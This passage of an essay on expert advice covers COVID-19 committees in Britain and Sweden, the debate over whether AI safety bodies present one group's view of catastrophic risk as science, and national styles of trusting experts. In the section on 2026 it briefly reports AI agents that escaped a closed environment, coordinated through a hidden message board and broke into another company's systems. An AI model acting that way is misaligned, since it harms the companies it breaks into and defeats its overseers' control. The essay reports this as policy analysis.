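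In Roger Pielke's terms, its members were issue advocates, but not stealthy ones, because anybody could hear what they wanted and why. Unlike Edmunds, they had no minister commissioning their work, so they had less reason to guess what a minister would accept. But "zero COVID" required a judgment about how much disruption was worthwhile, and the members were no better placed than SAGE to count the economic costs. The similar names also made it easier for viewers to think the two committees of scientists disagreed about the virus, when often they differed about how much to give up to stop it.

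### Sweden, where the agency led

Swedish ministers largely did follow scientists, as British ministers claimed to do. Sweden's Public Health Agency has a good deal of autonomy, and in 2020 it set most of the country's COVID-19 policy, which relied on advice and voluntary restraint. According to the Lokmat Times, an official commission concluded that "it was clear that the agency was setting the pace", and the government "had no objection".

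The final report of the Swedish Corona Commission (2022) praises much of the policy and criticises the way the government made it. Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021, though at times in the spring of 2020 its death rate was among the highest. The Commission thought voluntary measures were "fundamentally correct" because they left people more freedom. But it thought the measures were too few and too late, and that Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and similar places in mid-March 2020.

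The Commission also found that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the agency, where one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible for the assessments. It called this unsatisfactory in a serious crisis. One can agree even if one thinks the director-general was mostly right, because Swedes could vote out the government but not him. Euronews (2022) noted that the criticisms could hurt the governing Social Democrats in that year's election.

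Ministers could have done more without expertise in epidemiology. On 8 October 2020 the government received information suggesting that the autumn would be worse than the agency's worst-case scenario. The Commission thought the government should have prepared further measures at once, beyond the household quarantine the agency had recommended. It also found it hard to understand why ministers had been content with three scenarios for a whole year and hadn't asked for regular updates until late November.

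The Commission compared Sweden's emergency spending with its disease control. On 11 March 2020 the government and its allies in parliament agreed an emergency budget, and they went on to put speed before precision. Sweden spent only half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside for special measures that year. In disease control, the law required measures to rest on "science and proven experience", and the agency waited for evidence. So ministers acted on weak evidence when a false alarm would leave money unspent, while the agency demanded strong evidence when a false alarm would restrict people's freedom. That difference is partly defensible, but the Commission thought it went too far in March 2020, because nobody had a workable plan to protect the old while the agency waited.

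Reactions to the report varied. Sweden's health minister, Lena Hallengren, told The Local that it was good the Commission had approved of the overall strategy. Brusselaers and colleagues (2022) were much harsher in *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*. They wrote that the agency needed to re-establish the scientific method, recommended a separate, independent institute for infectious diseases, and complained that decision-makers were not accountable.

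The Swedish and British investigators also disagree about lockdowns. The UK Inquiry says the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives". The Swedish Commission thought their effect was "highly uncertain", because many countries that locked down did much worse than Sweden. That is a weak argument, since countries with bad outbreaks had more reason to lock down. But the British figure of 23,000 deaths comes from a model of events that didn't happen, so nobody can check it against a count.

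### The same faults in AI advice

For most of the spring of 2020, outsiders could read some of SAGE's papers but none of its minutes, which made it easier for ministers to use scientific advice as cover for their decisions. The British government has been more open about its AI advice so far. AISI published its directors' letter to Andy Burnham at his request, the day after they wrote it. Readers can therefore see that the directors were "highly uncertain" and that the guardrails Burnham proposed are his own, but they can't tell whether other scientists at AISI disagreed.

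The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is closer to the British press conferences, because an official defended it by citing an assessment that the government had not published. SAGE's minutes at least came out after ten weeks. Security is sometimes a better excuse for secrecy about AI than it was about an epidemic, but it would justify withholding the method of an attack, not the conclusion or the testers' confidence in it. Few governments seem tempted to use the UN panel to deflect responsibility for their decisions, since they can more easily ignore it.

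It is harder to tell whether AI advisers avoid options that they think politicians would reject. There is no public evidence that AISI's staff do, but there was none about SPI-M-O either until Edmunds gave his. Committee minutes don't list the studies that nobody thought worth doing. AISI's staff work for a ministry that wants people to adopt AI, and they depend on companies' goodwill for access to models. They might naturally spend little time studying what would happen if Britain tried to keep a model off the market. A minister who had never seen such a study might then conclude that the idea wasn't serious.

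Hallett recommends that governments tell their advisers what they are trying to achieve, and she lists the lack of stated "red lines" among the problems. Stating them would have helped Edmunds if ministers had told him that a lockdown was possible. But in early March they might well have ruled one out, giving his group even less reason to model it. Her menu of options seems the safer remedy, provided that it includes measures ministers don't currently like. The EU's AI Act already provides part of such a menu. It lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the things the Commission may ask of a developer, so the scientific panel doesn't have to guess whether anyone would consider them.

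The third fault was leaving economic and social knowledge out of the advice. *Far from Well*, a study of Britain since the pandemic, argues that policymakers may have relied too much on the medical sciences and too little on social science. AISI's hacking tests have a similar gap. A minister who wanted to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra would know how often it broke into the test range, but not how many flaws defenders would miss without it or what programmers would lose. The UN panel does better because its report covers jobs and economic growth as well as safety, though it doesn't estimate the cost of particular rules.

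Adding an economics ministry isn't enough to fix this. In September 2020, when British ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a Treasury paper advised the chancellor to "push back strongly". The paper called the lockdown's economic effects "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without it. A few weeks later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". A business department could make the same mistake over AI if it warned that a rule would ruin British companies but did not estimate what a successful cyberattack would cost them. Hallett wants governments to publish economic advice as well as scientific advice in an emergency, so that outsiders can find such gaps.

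### What the hospitals could show

The comparison with COVID-19 fails in several respects. The British government could close restaurants on its own, but the most capable AI models belong to American companies. Most of the early data on the virus came from public hospitals, whereas AI developers decide which models AISI may test.

The biggest difference is how quickly people could find out they were wrong. A forecast of how many patients would be in intensive care could be checked against the actual number within weeks, though somebody still had to decide what to count. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Following the science in the COVID-19 pandemic*, the philosopher John Dupré asks whether a person has died from the virus if they would have died within a week anyway. By early 2022, Sweden had two official figures for deaths from COVID-19. One, a little over 15,000, counted cases in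 which a doctor had named the disease as the underlying cause. The other, 16,441, came from a faster method that could include people who had died of something else. But the two figures differ by less than a tenth, so either would have shown that a forecast was wrong by a factor of five.

Vallance and his colleagues had to admit that they were wrong about a manageable summer wave, because the hospitals were filling up. Some claims about AI are just as easy to check. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did before the year ended. The directors said only that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, so if they are wrong, there will be no particular month when they have to admit it.

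## The charge that one view of AI risk is presented as science

People tend to look at who gave a warning when nobody can yet check it. Critics of AI safety bodies say that a fairly small group, who feared that AI might destroy humanity long before there was much evidence either way, has made its own priorities the official account of AI risk.

The charge concerns *framing*, the choice of which questions, harms and evidence an assessment takes up. In premises, it runs like this:

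1. A small network of people assumes that the gravest danger from AI is a future catastrophe, such as human extinction.
2. This network supplies much of the staff, money and literature that AI safety bodies rely on.
3. The bodies therefore give catastrophic risks more attention, and other harms less, than people with different assumptions would.
4. They present this choice of subject as neutral science.
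5. So governments mistake one group's view of what matters for a scientific finding.

One view of AI risk can be presented as science without anyone lying or getting a measurement wrong. An institute could report every hacking test correctly and still mislead a minister who assumed its tests covered everything worth worrying about. Even if the network were right about catastrophe, the charge would stand if readers couldn't see that somebody had chosen what to study.

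### Who makes the charge

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made an early version of this charge in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models, which later became AISI. Lazar and Nelson wrote that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was "inadequate to address critical questions". They thought only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit AI's "current and potential dangers". They took future dangers seriously but objected to leaving them to engineers.

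*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes the AI safety network as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examine how the community forms through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads about superintelligence in a campus group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading forum papers on how to make those models safer. They argue that one has to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, but not that the student's beliefs are false.

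The harshest version of this charge comes from Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher, whose 2024 paper is the starting point of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that people who pursue it use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". Their accusation is mainly against the people trying to build such systems, so it applies less well to a government institute that builds none.

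Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree mainly with the forecast of uncontrollable superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They present this as one worldview and the superintelligence forecast as a rival one. On their account, a body that took the superintelligence forecast for granted would have chosen a worldview before testing anything.

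Critics on the American right charge that safety is a cover for regulation or censorship. Howard Lutnick made a similar claim when he renamed the US institute. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, claimed that "propaganda money" from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence, Fortune (2025) reported, was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides one foundation's grants, so the poll shows very little about what caused the gap. In July 2026 Rep. Gooden's office (2026) went further, asking the Justice Department in a letter to examine whether AI campaigners were properly disclosing money connected to hostile governments.

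No institute could satisfy all of these critics. Lazar and Nelson want AI safety to include more of society. Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people were already confusing the survival of civilisation with the diversity of AI-generated images, and that this confusion suited campaigners for diversity. If AISI broadened its scope to answer Lazar and Nelson, it would give Solana more to object to.

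Part of the dispute is about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, on which research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. Under that definition, biased hiring software is as much a safety problem as an AI that escapes control. They point out that people in the field often don't use the term this way, so a reader of a "safety report" may expect a broader document than the writers intended.

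Critics were still making the charge in 2026. In July, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interpreted Ahmed and colleagues' study as a warning about intellectual monoculture, in which a small group relies on trust and reputation and strongly influences policy. It proposed a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and document their work so that outsiders could challenge it. In November, *Whose Safety?* (2026) discussed anti-Blackness in AI safety and cited Ahmed and colleagues.

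### Who writes with whom

If the network is as closed as its critics think, that should be visible in the research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They defined "safety" as work on topics such as deceptive models and loss of control, and "ethics" as work on topics such as bias, fairness and accountability.

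The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Only 609 papers covered both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set, and found that 83.1 per cent were between people in the same field.

This is good evidence of a divide, though some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures make it look less dramatic. About half of those 4,564 authors had done some work that touched both fields. One could reach 16.9 per cent of ethics authors within five co-author steps of a safety author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with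 shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few well-connected people has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

The ethics researchers were nearly as insular as the safety researchers. Of collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, and for ethics the figure was 68.2 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is unusual in this respect. Perhaps most academic fields would look like an epistemic community to someone who studied their forums closely enough.

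Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the first premise in a different way, by asking what AI safety research is about. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed the references of 11 influential papers. They read 2,783 titles and abstracts, then the full text of the papers that looked relevant, and sorted the 383 they kept by the type of risk each addressed.

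The most common of the eight types was noise and outliers, meaning unusual or corrupted data that makes a system fail. Lack of monitoring came second. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which included the papers on AI as a threat to human existence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety mostly continues older kinds of safety engineering, such as work on aircraft, and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing extinction.

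Their method helped produce this result. They searched for "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings up many papers about noisy data. They also left out most work that had not been peer reviewed, as well as the web forums, which are among the places where Ahmed and colleagues found the network. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises people worried about extinction for building their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Both studies may be right, because a large, varied field of safety engineering exists alongside a smaller community with its own forums that talks mainly about catastrophe.

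That matters for the charge because a government that wanted "AI safety" could have hired from either. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it covers nothing the institutes have published since. Neither study examined what an AI safety body reads or cites.

### Staff and money

British policy changed quickly in 2023. In March, the government's white paper on AI described existential risks as "high impact, low probability". By autumn, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had set up an AI safety taskforce and invited other governments to a summit. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but did not give their number.

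These researchers may well have helped change Sunak's mind. But OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March, and in May prominent people in the industry signed a letter about the "risk of extinction from AI". A critic would add that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the letter, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

The best-documented individual case is that of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the British taskforce and later became head of AI safety at the American institute. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that he had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was a technical adviser to the foundation and lived with its executive director. The British ministry did not reply when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential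 appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited unnamed sources who said some NIST staff feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

Christiano was also an obvious candidate. He had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots usable, and he was one of several people appointed together in April 2024. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Phib, 2024), the Commerce Department announcement shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, also named Rob Reich as senior adviser. Reich, a Stanford political theorist, wrote a book about how big philanthropy fails democracy, so he was hardly beholden to the donors. A few well-known appointments can show that the network had a place in both institutes, but not how much of the staff it supplied.

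Money is better documented, though mostly for other parts of Washington. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays AI specialists to work in government. Politico found that by October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's technology think tank $97 million since 2019.

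Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that it valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that nine fellows had gone to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones by autumn 2025. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

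Zwetsloot also pointed out, and critics largely accept, that Congress has few technical experts of its own. Somebody was going to fill that gap, but a critic can reply that it matters who does. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

None of this money went to AISI, which the British government funds. Britain also funds the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. For these bodies, the second premise depends on an indirect route, in which donors fund the fellowships, research groups and papers from which the bodies later draw staff and evidence. That route is plausible, but heavy donor spending on one kind of research doesn't show how much an institute relied on that research.

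Some of the larger figures need care. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a partisan American group, counts $5.9 billion that a class of wealthy donors has spent and $37.8 billion that they have only promised. Coefficient Giving said in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total covers all its causes. It expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health.

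A newer worry about money points in the opposite direction. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported in September that Redwood had received the $36m from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Most of Coefficient's money has so far come from Facebook shares, but much of the new money for AI philanthropy is expected to come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the grantees examine.

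Sacks thinks the donors pay for alarm. If their wealth depends on AI companies, they might equally prefer reassurance, or more scrutiny of one company than another. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends its role by arguing that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Sunak's later career raises a similar doubt. In 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment that ACOBA, the official watchdog, examined in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). AISI, which he founded, tests Anthropic's models. The appointment doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2023, but conflict-of-interest rules exist for ties like this, which have little to do with anyone's view of extinction.

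### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Defenders often reply that who first had an idea doesn't make it false. They are right, and this is a serious problem for Gebru and Torres's version of the charge. Even if some early enthusiasts for general AI held repugnant views about race and intelligence, today's models might still be able to break into a network.

Who makes a claim matters more when other people can't check it. GPT-6.2 Astra got into AISI's test range in 12 out of 12 runs, and the testers' beliefs about the distant future don't change that count. But when AISI's directors wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, they were making a judgment under great uncertainty. Readers have to rely partly on that judgment, so they may reasonably want to know what else the directors believe and who trained them.

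The reply also does not answer Lazar and Nelson, who objected to the choice of questions. Their objection is better judged by what the bodies cover and what they say about that coverage.

In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues state that they have narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists subjects that the 2025 edition covered and this one doesn't, including bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. (Roytburg and Miller accuse the 2025 edition of largely neglecting bias, which is hard to reconcile with this footnote. Their complaint fits the 2026 edition better, but that came out two months after their paper.) The fourth premise therefore fails for this report, at least for readers who get to page 9. A minister who hears only the title might still suppose that privacy isn't a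 safety matter.

Catastrophe doesn't dominate the 2026 edition either. Going by its table of contents, the sections on particular risks fill 51 pages. Loss of control gets eight, more than any other single risk, while jobs and human autonomy together get 12. Most of the rest covers fraud, manipulation, hacking, weapons and unreliable systems. The report also applies the "emerging" test loosely. It includes sexual images made without consent but excludes biased decisions, though both already harm people.

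Several critics helped to produce the report. Nelson and Narayanan were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kapoor and Kasirzadeh were in the writing group. Deborah Raji, who told Politico that the fixation on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature", had contributed to the 2025 edition. Taking part doesn't mean that they endorsed the scope, and advisers can be overruled. But a network that wanted to exclude other views would not have chosen them.

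Bengio and colleagues justify the 2026 edition's narrower scope partly by pointing to the UN's scientific panel, which covers the broader concerns. The panel's first report dealt with persuasion, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries as well as safety, so the third premise describes that panel poorly. A government that reads both reports will get most of what the 2026 edition leaves out. But Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so their choices of what matters are not wholly independent.

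### What happened in 2026

Some critics used to say that there was nothing to assess. In 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that worry about cataclysmic AI was "speculative science fiction". He asked what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone was.

The first of these questions now has a partial answer. In the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment the company was running them in, coordinated through a hidden message board, and broke into another company's systems. AISI's results on Zero Energy came a few months later. Both events would have been hypothetical scenarios in 2023.

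His other two questions remain open. An agent that breaks into a company is evidence that AI systems can get past restrictions and do harm nobody asked for, but estimating how likely they are to destroy humanity still takes assumptions about how fast capabilities will grow and how well people will respond. Somebody with Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook could point out that people noticed the breach, investigated it and tightened their controls, much as they do after an air crash. Somebody who expects superintelligence could answer that people might not notice a more capable system. The incident should make both of them more worried about agents, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

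Redwood's grant slightly complicates the use of this evidence. One Redwood scientist and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI, and much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved comes from people in the field that the critics distrust. Any explanation of why the agents broke in depends on these people's interpretation, although the fact that the break-in happened does not.

AISI has also underestimated the danger, which an alarmist institute would have been unlikely to do. It wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. This is weak evidence against the charge, because it is only one forecast and people who have spent five months building a hard test may simply be proud of it.

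### Every scope leaves something out

A body that studied only present harms would also be making a choice. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, said in a 2025 position paper that it concentrates on what AI is doing now or will do soon. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects that one school of thought about them gets outsized resources. The 2026 report makes nearly the opposite choice, concentrating on the frontier and leaving the broader concerns to others. Both choices are defensible as long as readers know about them.

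Present harms have identifiable victims and better evidence, which is the case for prioritizing them. But a rule that only harms that have already happened should be assessed sets a very high standard of proof for new dangers, and implies that missing one would do little damage. If the British institute had followed this rule, it would have had no reason to build a hacking range in the months before a model could complete it.

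A scope limited to security leaves out different people. Since its renaming, AISI has looked at what criminals and hostile states might do with AI but not at bias. If a public agency's software wrongly accuses someone of fraud, AI has harmed that person without an attacker or a loss of control, so neither the security scope nor the catastrophic one would cover the case. The minister who narrowed AISI's scope had no known ties to effective altruism, which suggests that the network isn't the only reason for a narrow scope.

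### How to test the charge against a particular body

The charge may be true of some bodies but not others, and much of the argument about it relies on anecdotes that could be replaced with counts.

| What to examine | What would support the charge | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sources that a report cites | They come mostly from safety researchers, even on subjects that ethics researchers have studied more | The mix changes with the subject |
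| The past employers and funders of everyone with a say over scope | Most share a few, and the body passed over qualified people from elsewhere | They vary, or few others applied |
| Records of how the body chose its subjects | Staff dropped subjects without giving reasons | Ministers or a mixed committee chose, and gave reasons |
| Past forecasts | The errors mostly overstate danger | The errors go both ways |
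| A second reading of the same results by people with other assumptions | They reach different conclusions | They reach much the same ones |

Anyone could carry out the first check on the International AI Safety Report, since its references are public. They would take a random sample of references from each chapter, sort them roughly as Roytburg and Miller sorted papers, and see whether, for example, the chapter on jobs relies on labour economists or on AI forecasters. People from both camps should do the sorting, because the choice of keywords would otherwise reopen the original dispute.

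For AISI, the third check gives some evidence against the charge. The government included bias in the institute's work in 2023, and a minister removed it in 2025. If the network had controlled the scope in 2023, it would probably have chosen a narrower one. But any influence the network had would probably appear in the advice officials gave ministers, which isn't public for either decision. The second check would require AISI to publish more about its staff than a few directors' biographies.

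The fifth check would suit the directors' statement about whether current safety techniques "will be adequate". AISI could give the studies behind it to two small groups, one chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor and the other by Redwood, and ask each to write a summary without seeing the directors' version. If the groups disagree about how well the techniques worked in the experiments, the directors' assumptions probably affected their reading of the science. If both groups report the same results and differ only over the word "adequate", that would suggest the directors read the studies fairly.

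## National styles of accepting expert claims

Two independent summaries of the evidence might settle the argument about the AISI directors' letter in one country but not in another, because people in different countries expect different things of experts. Some mainly want to see the data, while others want to know who is speaking or whether everyone with a stake was represented on the committee.

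Sheila Jasanoff called such expectations a country's *civic epistemology* in *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compares the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. *Civic Epistemologies* defines the term as the culturally specific ways in which people expect the state's knowledge to be "produced, tested, and put to use in decisionmaking". The term covers attitudes as well as procedures such as hearings and lawsuits. *Designs on Nature* compares the three countries on six dimensions.

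| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people make public knowledge | Rival interests put forward competing claims | People with a record of public service advise | Established institutions deliberate |
| Why people trust it | They start from distrust and rely on the law | They trust particular people | They trust people who hold recognised roles |
| How experts demonstrate a claim | By showing that a technology works in use | By pointing to shared observations | By expert reasoning |
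| What counts as objective | Numbers and formal analysis | The outcome of consultation | The outcome of reasoned negotiation |
| What makes someone an expert | Professional skill | Experience | Training, skill and experience |
| How much outsiders see | A lot | It varies | Little |

In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), Jasanoff argues that people in each country examine one part of expert advice and neglect the others. Americans concentrate on the knowledge, the British on the expert and Germans on the committee. A German committee is supposed to be a small model of the society its advice affects, and legislation often specifies in detail who sits on it. Each member is almost an ambassador for a recognised point of view.

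All three habits have drawbacks. In Britain, a small group of respected people can be wrong together, as Jasanoff thinks happened with mad cow disease. A committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to threaten humans, but in 1996 ministers had to announce that it had probably killed some people. In Germany, once a committee includes every accepted viewpoint, citizens outside it have little chance to intervene.

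Americans tend to turn a dispute about who controls the experts into one about whether the science is pure. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside reviews of important scientific documents from federal agencies, perhaps 200 or more a year. It received 187 written comments, about two-thirds of them critical. In 2004 it narrowed the plan but kept the central idea. The office said it wanted better science, but Jasanoff, who had asked it to withdraw the plan, thought this language hid a transfer of power from the agencies to the White House.

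### The same medicine under three laws

Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) uses abortion law as one of its examples. Doctors in all three countries know much the same about when a fetus can survive outside the womb, but the countries have used that knowledge differently in their laws.

Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 left two doctors to decide whether a woman met the legal conditions for an abortion. Parliament cut the time limit from 28 weeks to 24 in 1990. Jasanoff's sources told her that doctors firmly agreed on the lower limit, and there was hardly any public argument about women's rights or the status of the embryo.

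The US Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). It confirmed in 1992 that a state could put the life of the fetus first once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Whether a fetus can survive is a medical question, but because judges had made survival the limit of a right, anyone who wanted a different limit had to argue for it in court.

Germany's Constitutional Court held, as a matter of principle, that an embryo has full human dignity from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. After reunification, legislators kept abortion a crime but allowed exceptions for women who had been to counselling.

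When Jasanoff wrote, women in Britain, the United States and Germany could all have an abortion in the early months, but the legal reasons were quite different. Suppose doctors then found that a fetus could survive two weeks earlier than they had thought. In Britain, this might have lowered the time limit, if the doctors agreed. In the United States, it would have given both sides new material for a lawsuit. It would have mattered less in Germany, where the court's principle didn't depend on survival.

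The example suggests that a country's style affects the reasons people give for a policy more than the policy itself. Style alone does not determine policy. Nobody could have predicted that the Supreme Court would overturn *Roe* in 2022 just from knowing that Americans like to contest things in court.

### Sixteen countries and one virus

COVID-19 let researchers compare how people in many countries responded to expert advice about the same threat. In *Comparative Covid Response* (2021), Jasanoff, Stephen Hilgartner and colleagues reported on 16 countries, with the help of more than 60 researchers. They sorted the countries into three classes by how well each had managed health, the economy and politics.

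| Class | Countries | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Control | China, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan | The government responded coherently and largely controlled the situation |
| Consensus | Australia, Austria, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden | People broadly agreed on what to do, often at a high economic cost |
| Chaos | Brazil, India, Italy, the UK, the US | People fought over both goals and measures |

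Jasanoff and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to each one's *social compact*, its shared understanding of what citizens and the state owe each other and whose knowledge counts. Wealth and scientific strength did not explain the pattern. The United States had ranked first in a worldwide index of readiness for epidemics but ended up in the chaos class. The main finding, according to Jasanoff and Hilgartner's *A Stress Test for Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), was that people's trust in experts was closely connected to their trust in political institutions.

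In a March 2021 poll, 82 per cent of Democrats but only 41 per cent of Republicans called the Covid-19 outbreak a major threat to Americans' health, while about 82 per cent in both parties called it a major threat to the economy. People could see closed shops for themselves, but most had to take the danger to the whole population on trust. While the far right in Germany and the United States opposed masks, Sweden's far-right party attacked the Public Health Agency for not recommending them. Ignorance of what masks do does not easily explain both positions.

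The classes are weaker evidence. Jasanoff and colleagues report that control countries did best and chaos countries did worst in the short term, but they had defined the classes partly by how well countries did. Trust may also result from success. Taiwan had seven Covid deaths by the end of 2020, so people there had good reason to trust their government. The researchers call their classification schematic and their findings tentative, and how well countries were doing did change later.

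The classes don't match civic epistemologies either. Germany and France are both consensus countries, but Germany relied on a long-established body, the Robert Koch Institute, while France set up a new council of ten medical scientists, two social scientists and the head of an anti-poverty group, which people complained was too close to the president. Britain, where people supposedly trust individual experts, is classed as a chaos country, although the rival to SAGE partly fits the theory because a former chief scientific adviser led it. For AI safety bodies, the most useful lesson may be that a well-designed committee won't make people believe its findings if they distrust the government that set it up.

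### What was predictable about the AI bodies

In early 2023, someone using Jasanoff's theory to predict how governments would organise advice on AI might have expected the United States to publish numbers and methods that opponents could attack. They would have expected Britain to gather a few respected people and rely on their judgment, and a German-style body to have its seats allocated among fields and interests by law.

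Britain fits Jasanoff's account fairly well. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Araujo, Fort and Guest, the government recruited dozens of researchers, including some of the world's best AI safety experts. When AISI's directors later wrote to Andy Burnham, they admitted to being highly uncertain, so much of the letter's force came from their standing. But few of these people had made their names through long public service, as Jasanoff's British experts had. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the taskforce that became the institute, was a technology investor. The institute is also best known for test results, such as 12 successes in 12 runs, which look more like the American style she describes.

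The United States put its institute inside NIST, a measurement agency, and CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models was full of percentages. Both facts fit the theory that numbers persuade Americans, but the later halt to public reports does not. A defender of the theory could say that members of both parties complained because the halt broke an American custom. But people also complained about secrecy in Britain in 2020, so complaints alone don't distinguish the two countries.

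The EU's scientific panel has a legal basis and formal rules for choosing its members, which resembles the German approach. However, its members must be independent of AI developers, whereas a German committee would normally include representatives of the affected industry. The EU also has 27 member states, and there is no reason to think that Spaniards and Poles test expert claims the way Germans do.

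In Asia the fit is harder to judge. Singapore made an existing research centre its AI safety institute in 2024. Jasanoff and colleagues describe Singaporeans as trusting a paternalistic state to act for them, so they might not need a new body to reassure them. But reusing a centre is also cheaper, which could also explain the choice. Japan put its institute under the government's science and technology council. During the pandemic, a newly created group of experts in Japan faced the same doubts about independence as the French council, so a new AI institute there might have to earn its authority slowly.

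China had an AI Safety Network in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it, and its website was in English with no Chinese version. We can't learn from the network how Chinese people come to accept a finding. In India, people discussing AI at the time focused mostly on health, education and farming, which suggests they would judge a safety institute partly by whether it helped with those.

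Jasanoff developed her theory from three rich Western democracies, so a poor fit elsewhere wouldn't refute it. She has argued that it can be applied in other countries. STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics* describes a seminar at which she proposed comparing the inquiries into the 9/11 attacks, mad cow disease in Britain and the gas disaster at Bhopal in India. China is a harder case, because censorship limits how far people can test official claims in public, and outsiders can't easily tell acceptance from silence.

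### Simpler explanations

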